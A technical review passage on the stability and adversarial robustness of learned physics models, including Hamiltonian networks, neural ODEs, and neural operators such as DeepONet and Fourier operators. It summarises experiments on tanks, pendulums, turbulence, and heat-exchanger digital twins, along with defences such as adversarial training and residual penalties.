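In *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025) give the model a bowl-shaped energy, as in the contractive Hamiltonian classifiers, along with damping and external inputs. When there are no inputs and damping acts in every direction, every trajectory ends at the energy's lowest point. They compare this design with neural ODEs and with port-Hamiltonian networks whose energy can have any shape.

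One test used measurements from a real apparatus, in which a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one. The researchers trained each model 20 times on one recording of 1,024 measurements. They then extended the test recording by 400 seconds with the pump off, which should empty both tanks. The stable networks forecast this correctly because their design sets the resting state at zero. When the network had to learn the resting state, it predicted a resting sensor reading between −0.2 and 0.43 volts instead of zero. Some neural ODEs and unconstrained port-Hamiltonian networks predicted water levels that rose and fell with the pump off.

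In another test, the pump voltage rose steadily from 1 to 8 volts until the tanks overflowed and the sensor reading stopped at 10 volts. The stable networks reproduced this limit up to a pump voltage of about 7, and the other models did not.

The group also built a fast substitute for a simulation of metal 3D printing. They trained it on only two of 25 simulated temperature histories, each compressed to 40 numbers per moment. The stable network's error peaked below 30 kelvin and then fell as the metal cooled, while the errors of the other two designs grew rapidly.

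The unconstrained port-Hamiltonian networks did about as badly as the neural ODEs in these tests, although they had the same damping and input terms as the constrained networks. Most of the gain therefore comes from the bowl shape rather than from the Hamiltonian form. The tests varied the inputs or the forecast length more than the starting state.

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, reached a similar conclusion with world models, which are learned simulators that repeatedly predict the next state. Their model uses a generalised Hamiltonian form with a damping term that can only remove energy. In their main test, charged particles on a ring exchange energy with electromagnetic waves. The training episodes lasted 500 steps, and the forecasts ran for 50,000.

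The structured model stayed bounded in all five training runs, while an unstructured model of equal size diverged in all five. Without the requirement that the energy rise in every direction, the structured model still fitted the training data, but its long forecasts diverged. It also diverged in four of five runs when it learned the force on the particles and the particles' effect on the waves separately, because small mismatches between the two added energy in every cycle. Even when the forecasts stayed bounded, the energy was off by 5 to 12 per cent in the worst episodes.

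Wang and colleagues then disturbed the state mid-forecast. After a sudden change in velocity, the structured model's error was 0.85 times its earlier value on the ring and 1.14 times on a two-dimensional grid. The unstructured model had diverged, so it offers no useful comparison. A smooth bump added to the electromagnetic field did more harm. The group's explanation is that the system could have reached the state after the velocity change by itself, but not the state with the bump. An attacker who could change the field would look for disturbances that create such unreachable states.

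### When the built-in structure is wrong

A guarantee about the model is useful only if the real system has the same property. Wang and colleagues tested this by fitting a model whose energy had to be quadratic to a system whose energy also contained a fourth-power term. The lowest training error the model could reach rose by four orders of magnitude. Once the fourth-power term was strong enough, an unstructured network of the same size fitted the data better. Their damping term was similarly limited. When they fitted it to a system that gains energy through damping, the learned damping rate stayed at zero, while a version that allowed either sign fitted the data.

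Such failures are easy to notice because the training error is large, but the bowl-shaped energy can also cause a failure that is harder to detect. Roth and colleagues restrict their method to systems with a single resting state. Suppose someone used it for a ball that rolls with friction in a landscape with two valleys, and all the recordings ended in the left one. The model could fit every recording, but it would send every ball to the left valley, including those that really roll to the right. It would also respond very little to small changes in a start near the ridge, where the real ball is very sensitive to them. Its excess sensitivity would be large even though its own sensitivity would be low.

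### More starting states instead of more structure

An ordinary neural ODE may predict poorly from a new starting state simply because its training covered too few. Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *MPINeuralODE*, studied this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which predator and prey numbers rise and fall in closed cycles that conserve a quantity $H$. Their baseline neural ODE trained on 32 starting states. The improved version drew 128 from a wider range in every training round, cut each trajectory into four segments and penalised gaps between segments. It also had a physics penalty.

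With both the additional starting states and segments and the physics penalty, the mean squared error from unseen starting states fell from 20.5 to 15.6, and the average relative error in $H$ fell from 1.08 to 0.93. Either change alone gave most of the reduction in mean squared error, which was 16.1 with only the additional starting states and segments and 16.6 with only the physics penalty. On familiar starting states, the combined method's error rose from 1.3 to 3.3.

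These gains are modest. An error of 15.6 means the forecast populations were typically off by about 4, while the equilibrium populations are 3 and 1.5. A relative error of 0.93 in a conserved quantity means the model had not learned to conserve it. The physics penalty measures the distance between the learned velocity and the true Lotka–Volterra velocity, so it depends on the governing equations, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of them. A fit that used those equations, with only four coefficients unknown, reached an error of about three millionths.

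They did not try a Hamiltonian network, although the system suits one. In terms of the logarithms $u=\ln x$ and $w=\ln y$ of the two populations, the equations are

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial w},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial u},$$

which is Hamiltonian form up to a sign. A network that learned $H$ in these coordinates would conserve its own version of it by design.

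### From new starting states to the worst case

There is little evidence on random noise. Wang and colleagues report that the structured model kept its advantage with 5 per cent noise in the training data. Brantner and Tyranowski tested a spring whose frequency fluctuates at random and found lower average errors for their structured network over 2,401 trajectories. The random fluctuation is part of the system itself, and both networks receive its exact values as inputs. Neither experiment measures how a forecast responds to noise in the starting state.

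The starting states meant to be unfamiliar were mostly fairly similar to the training states. In the damped-spring test, the 400 training states formed a regular grid, and every test state was within 0.075 of one of them. Kemunto and colleagues drew their test states from the same range as their training states, and no test pendulum swung more than about 81 degrees from its lowest point.

The most sensitive starting states lie outside that range. In the study's units, a pendulum that passes its lowest point with a momentum of 1.9999 swings back just before the top, while one with a momentum of 2.0001 goes over the top. Their energies differ by 0.0004. An error of 0.0002 in the learned energy, which is typical of the Hamiltonian network on much gentler swings, could make the model predict the wrong motion. For the Kepler problem, the group also left out orbits that pass close to the centre,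 where gravity changes fastest.

None of these studies searched for the most damaging perturbation, and there seems to be no published adversarial test comparing a Hamiltonian network with an unconstrained neural ODE on the same physical system. Errors from unseen starting states provide partial evidence. If a model's forecast is off by $e_1$ from one start and by $e_2$ from a nearby one, its response to the change between them differs from the true response by at most $e_1+e_2$. A model that is accurate from every start in a region therefore can't respond much more strongly than the true system to any perturbation within that region. But the published figures are averages and medians over a limited number of starts, so a few very large errors could go unnoticed.

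As with images, this risk grows with the number of coordinates. On average, a random change has 64 per cent of its length along the most sensitive direction for a pendulum, which has two coordinates, and 34 per cent for the Kepler problem, which has six. For a field on a 64 by 64 grid, as in one of the systems of Wang and colleagues, the share is about 1 per cent, so only a deliberate search would be likely to find the most sensitive direction.

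Such a search would need no new methods, because the attacks that compare neural operators with a trusted solver would work here too. The pendulum has only two coordinates, so the search would not need gradients. One could run both networks and the true equation from every point of a fine grid around each test state and record the largest error.

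## What have attacks on learned models of physical systems found?

Researchers have searched for the small input changes that cause the largest errors in neural operators, which predict whole fields, such as a fluid's velocity at every point. These changes raised the error several times over, and sometimes far more. Models that respected a physical law could still respond wrongly to input changes, a finding that is also relevant to Hamiltonian networks.

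### From states to whole fields

A neural operator takes a function as its input, for example the initial temperature along a rod, and returns another function, such as the temperature a second later. A computer stores both as long lists of values. One common design, the DeepONet, predicts the value at a location $\xi$ as

$$\hat u(\xi)=\sum_j b_j(a)\,t_j(\xi),$$

where one network computes the weights $b_j$ from the input function $a$ and another computes the patterns $t_j$ from the location. The Fourier neural operator instead splits the field into waves and learns how to change their strengths. Engineers use both as physics surrogates, which are learned models that stand in for a slow numerical simulation.

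A neural ODE learns a velocity, which a solver integrates to produce a trajectory. A neural operator usually produces the final field in one pass, without computing a trajectory. It therefore has no flow map whose singular values must come in pairs, and no energy that stays constant along a trajectory. Excess sensitivity applies to both kinds of model because it compares only the model's input-output map with the true one.

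### Attacks that consult the solver

Sun attacked Fourier neural operators trained on Burgers' equation, Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations for a viscous fluid in two dimensions. Burgers' equation describes a one-dimensional flow that steepens where fast fluid catches up with slow fluid, while viscosity smooths it. Darcy flow is steady seepage through a porous material. For Darcy flow, the model's input is a map of how easily fluid passes through each point, and the attacker may flip a limited number of points between two values.

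At every step of the attack, a numerical solver recomputes the true solution for the current altered input. The attacker uses the gradients of both the model and the solver to change the input so that the prediction moves further from the true solution. Sun compared this with attacks that push the prediction away from the model's earlier output or from the true solution for the original input. The table gives the average final distance between the prediction and the true solution for the altered input. Distances and budgets are not comparable between equations.

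| Equation | Budget | Away from earlier output | Away from old solution | Away from new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers | 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy | 100 flips | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy | 875 flips | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

On Burgers' equation, increasing the attack budget eightfold raised the error 5.6-fold when the attack's objective used the new solution. With the other two objectives, the error did not grow. Someone who ran only those two attacks would have concluded that the model was robust. Weak attacks on image classifiers similarly gave accuracies that hardly depended on the budget.

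The most damaging perturbations of the Burgers and Navier–Stokes inputs oscillated rapidly in space. Sun's analysis suggests that a model can match the solver's strongest responses to an input and still respond differently to fine ripples. The attack would work unchanged on a neural ODE, but the ripples require a state with many coordinates, so they could arise in a model of a field on a grid but not in one of a single pendulum.

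### Training on the solver's answers

Sun then trained the models on attacked inputs, using the solver's solution for each one as the correct answer. This reduced the increase in squared error under attack from 0.0092 to 0.0031 for Burgers' equation and from 9.7 to 1.7 millionths for Darcy flow. Training on randomly perturbed inputs with correct answers helped less, leaving an increase of 0.0080 for Burgers' equation.

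A second experiment trained the model on randomly perturbed inputs but kept the original solutions as targets, as one would keep the label of a slightly altered photograph. On Burgers' equation, this made the rise in error 4.7 times larger than with no extra training, because the model had learned to keep its output fixed when the true solution changes. Keeping the original solutions did not have this effect on Darcy flow, perhaps because flipping a few points barely changes the true solution.

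In the Darcy case, training cut the damage from attacks by 82 per cent, even though the excess sensitivity in the worst direction nearly doubled, from 0.0013 to 0.0024. The damage fell because training made it harder for a small attack to add to the model's existing error. The higher excess sensitivity could matter more under a much larger attack budget.

The gains also varied with the test. The Darcy model fitted its original data less well after adversarial training. Sun attacked the Burgers models in several ways. Training on random perturbations with correct answers gave the lowest worst-case error on familiar kinds of input, while adversarial training gave the lowest on unfamiliar kinds.

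Differentiating through a solver takes a lot of time and memory. Sun could run only six rounds of training for Navier–Stokes, after which the error fell on 1,015 of 1,442 test datasets. Chen, Cao and Zhang (2026) examined flow surrogates in *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics*. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) report in *Staying on the Attractor* that Chen, Cao and Zhang judged conventional adversarial training impractical even in two dimensions.

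A neural ODE with a handful of coordinates would need very little computation, but a trusted solver is harder to get. If a model learns from recordings of a real pendulum, computing the correct answer from an unrecorded starting state requires already knowing the pendulum's equation.

### Small changes to a digital twin's inputs

A digital twin is a computer model that tracks a particular machine using its sensor readings. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) tested four neural operators that predict pressure and velocity in a heat exchanger from 102 input values. The operators' errors were 1.3 to 1.5 per cent on unaltered test data and reached 37 to 63 per cent under attack.

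The abstract attributes these errors to changes in fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs, which means a single value. In the detailed results, however, no model's error reached 40 per cent in any test case with one altered value, so the largest errors required more changes. With three altered values, one model's error exceeded 30 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, and another's did so in 13 per cent.

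Ordinary validation did not reveal the vulnerability because it averages the error over unaltered data, on which the four models were equally good. A standard check for unusual inputs also missed every successful single-value attack. Random changes of the same size almost never caused errors like those from the attacks.

The correct prediction depends on what the attacker changed. If the heat supply really changes, the prediction should change with it. If someone falsifies a sensor reading, the machine stays as it was, and even a perfect surrogate would predict the wrong field because its input is false. The altered values in this study stayed within the normal operating range, so the true flow would probably have changed by much less than 37 per cent. Most of the error therefore likely comes from the surrogate responding more strongly than the real flow would.

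One of the four designs can only output combinations of a small set of flow patterns learned from data. Roy and colleagues found that it was extremely sensitive to certain inputs, but that this restriction limited the error. The same could hold for a neural ODE whose states can't leave a bounded region, though the bound would only limit the largest error, not make the response correct. A neural ODE that computes its starting state from many sensors is vulnerable to the same kind of attack through its input layer.

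### One learned step, repeated

The turbulence model of Dai and colleagues is the closest of these surrogates to a neural ODE. It predicts the flow one short step ahead on a three-dimensional grid, then uses its own output as the next input. A neural ODE with a fixed-step solver also repeats one learned step, though usually a much smaller one.

Dai and colleagues measured how much one step enlarges a small deviation. In the most sensitive direction they found for each, the true dynamics enlarged it by a factor of 1.036 and the learned step by 2.86. These two directions were almost perpendicular, so the model was not merely exaggerating a real instability. In the true flow, viscosity reduced random fine-scale deviations to 42 per cent of their size after one step, but the model did not reduce them.

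The training data contained only states that occur in real turbulent flow, so they did not determine how the model should treat states slightly outside that set. The model's own errors soon produced such states, and the standard model failed after 21 steps.

To correct this, the group collected 242 additional states. Some came from the model's own long forecasts, some from attacks on the model, and some from directions chosen with the solver. The solver computed the true future of each state. Models trained on these states lasted 721 steps, and the learned step's worst amplification fell to 1.01. Without the states from attacks, the model lasted 396 steps.

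Here, attacks on the model alone produced better training data than attacks that also used the solver. Training on states that maximised the one-step error, found using the solver, extended the forecast to 45 steps. Training on a mixture chosen by attacking the model alone, to make it freeze, amplify deviations or break physical laws, extended it to 76. This doesn't contradict Sun, who wanted the largest error in a single prediction, whereas Dai and colleagues wanted a model that remains stable when it runs on its own output.

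### Penalising a change in the residual

The residual is the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the governing equation. For the Poisson equation $-u''=f$, which describes, for example, the sag of a loaded string, the residual of a prediction $\hat u$ is $r=-\hat u''-f$. A physics-informed network is trained to make the residual small, so it needs no solved examples.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, start with such a network and search for an altered input $a+\delta$ that makes the residual large. Training then minimises the residual at the altered input, along with the penalty

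$$Q=\frac{\|r(a+\delta)-r(a)\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Penalising a change in the prediction itself would teach the model to ignore real changes. The residual of a perfect model stays at zero however strongly the true solution responds.

For a linear equation $Au=Ba$, the penalty has a direct link to the excess response. The error $e=\hat u-u$ satisfies $r=Ae$, so

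$$e(a+\delta)-e(a)=A^{-1}\big[r(a+\delta)-r(a)\big].$$

If the residual changes little and $A^{-1}$ does not amplify much, the excess response is small. The proof for nonlinear equations needs further assumptions, which the group did not check for the trained models.

The tests compare three DeepONets. The first is trained only on the residual, the second is also trained on attacked inputs, and the third adds the penalty to both. The table gives relative errors in per cent at the larger of two attack budgets. Its last two columns give the sizes of the true response and StablePDENet's excess response, per unit of change in the input.

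| Equation | Residual only | With attacked inputs | StablePDENet | True response | Excess response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 106 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0.113 | 0.374 |
| Poisson | 1,560 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 0.0076 | 0.025 |
| Burgers | 89 | 28 | 16 | 0.314 | 0.225 |
| Helmholtz | 37 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 0.0143 | 0.0019 |

Training on attacked inputs produced most of the improvement, and the penalty then cut the remaining error by 28 to 55 per cent. On unaltered inputs, the penalised model's error rose from 1.2 to 2.3 per cent for the heat equation but fell for the Poisson and Helmholtz equations.

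These figures may overstate the robustness of the two defended models, because Huang and colleagues made every perturbation against the undefended network and applied it to all three. The defended models therefore faced only transferred attacks. Huang and colleagues describe this as a common stability test rather than a worst case. Even so, StablePDENet's excess response was more than three times the true response for the heat and Poisson equations.

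The undefended network's Poisson error was very large because its response was more than 1,200 times too strong. It was trained only on cubic polynomials, which have four coefficients, but its input was sampled at 100 points. Training therefore covered only four of 100 possible input directions, and the attacker could use the other 96. The Helmholtz attack could only combine the ten smooth waves that made up the training inputs, and it barely raised any model's error.

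Roy, Chakraborty and Alam combine two other defences, active learning and input denoising, in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*. Active learning attacks the current model, obtains the solver's answer where the model is weak and adds it to the training data. Input denoising cleans the input before the model receives it. Active learning needs solved examples but not the equation's derivatives, while StablePDENet needs the equation but no solved examples. Denoising can remove a false sensor reading, but it removes information the prediction should depend on if the ripple is real.

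These defences have not been ranked on a common test. Sun trained a Darcy model on inputs chosen for their large residuals, and its error rose by 4.0 millionths under attack, compared with 1.7 millionths for a model trained on inputs chosen with the solver. That experiment did not include the StablePDENet penalty.

For a neural ODE with velocity $f$, the residual against a known true velocity $f^*$ is $f-f^*$ along the trajectory. The matching penalty would push the Jacobian $Df$ toward $Df^*$ in the attacked directions. The growth of a velocity error over time replaces the factor $A^{-1}$. This growth can be exponential, so the penalty would give a weak guarantee for long forecasts of a chaotic system.

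### Plausible predictions that are wrong

A model's error can be large even when its residual is small. Huang and colleagues tested the Helmholtz equation, which describes standing waves, at a frequency very close to the third natural frequency. There, a residual shaped like the third wave causes an error about 470 times larger than an equal residual shaped like the tenth. Sun's residual-based attack on Darcy flow shows the reverse problem. The average error stayed at about 0.0245 whatever the attack's budget, while the attack that used the solver raised it to 0.077.

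A network can also have a small residual and still predict the wrong flow because the equation it was trained on is wrong. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained to model fluid in a closed cavity after someone had changed the Reynolds number, which sets how strongly viscosity acts, from 100 to 40. The training loss was 0.004, but the error against the intended flow was 128 per cent, worse than predicting no flow. This attack changed the training rather than an input, and a neural ODE trained with a wrong physics penalty could fail in the same way.

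The residual is still useful for finding doubtful predictions. *NeuroForge* (2026) ranks a surrogate's flow predictions and withholds the worst-looking tenth. Ranking by the residual alone achieved about 67 per cent of the error reduction possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. Adding the disagreement between several models raised this to 91 per cent. But some errors don't show up in the residual, and an attacker who knows about the check could search for them.

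A plausible energy is even weaker evidence. One turbulence model of Dai and colleagues kept its total energy within the accepted range for 674 steps, even though its flow had stopped moving at step 86. That range was wide, from about a seventh of the initial energy to seven times it. Making a standard model exactly obey another physical law, that the fluid neither compresses nor expands, delayed its failure from step 13 to step 14.

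Exact energy conservation does not guarantee an accurate forecast either. The earlier model of a ball on a hilltop had no energy error but a large state error. It still responds correctly to a changed start, because its velocity error is the same everywhere and cancels in the difference between two trajectories. An accurate forecast from an altered start therefore requires both a correct response to the change and an accurate forecast from the original start.

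A Hamiltonian network can also have an accurate energy and a wrong response. Suppose it learns the energy of the spring with $k=m=1$ with a tiny ripple added:

$$\hat H=\frac{q^2+p^2}{2}+0.0001\,\sin(100q).$$

The energy is wrong by at most 0.0001 and the force by at most 0.01, but the response to a small change depends on the second derivative of the energy, where the ripple is multiplied by $100^2$. The local stiffness therefore varies between 0 and 2 instead of staying at 1, and very small oscillations about the resting point run 29 per cent too fast. The exact flow still conserves $\hat H$, so its true energy never drifts by more than 0.0002.
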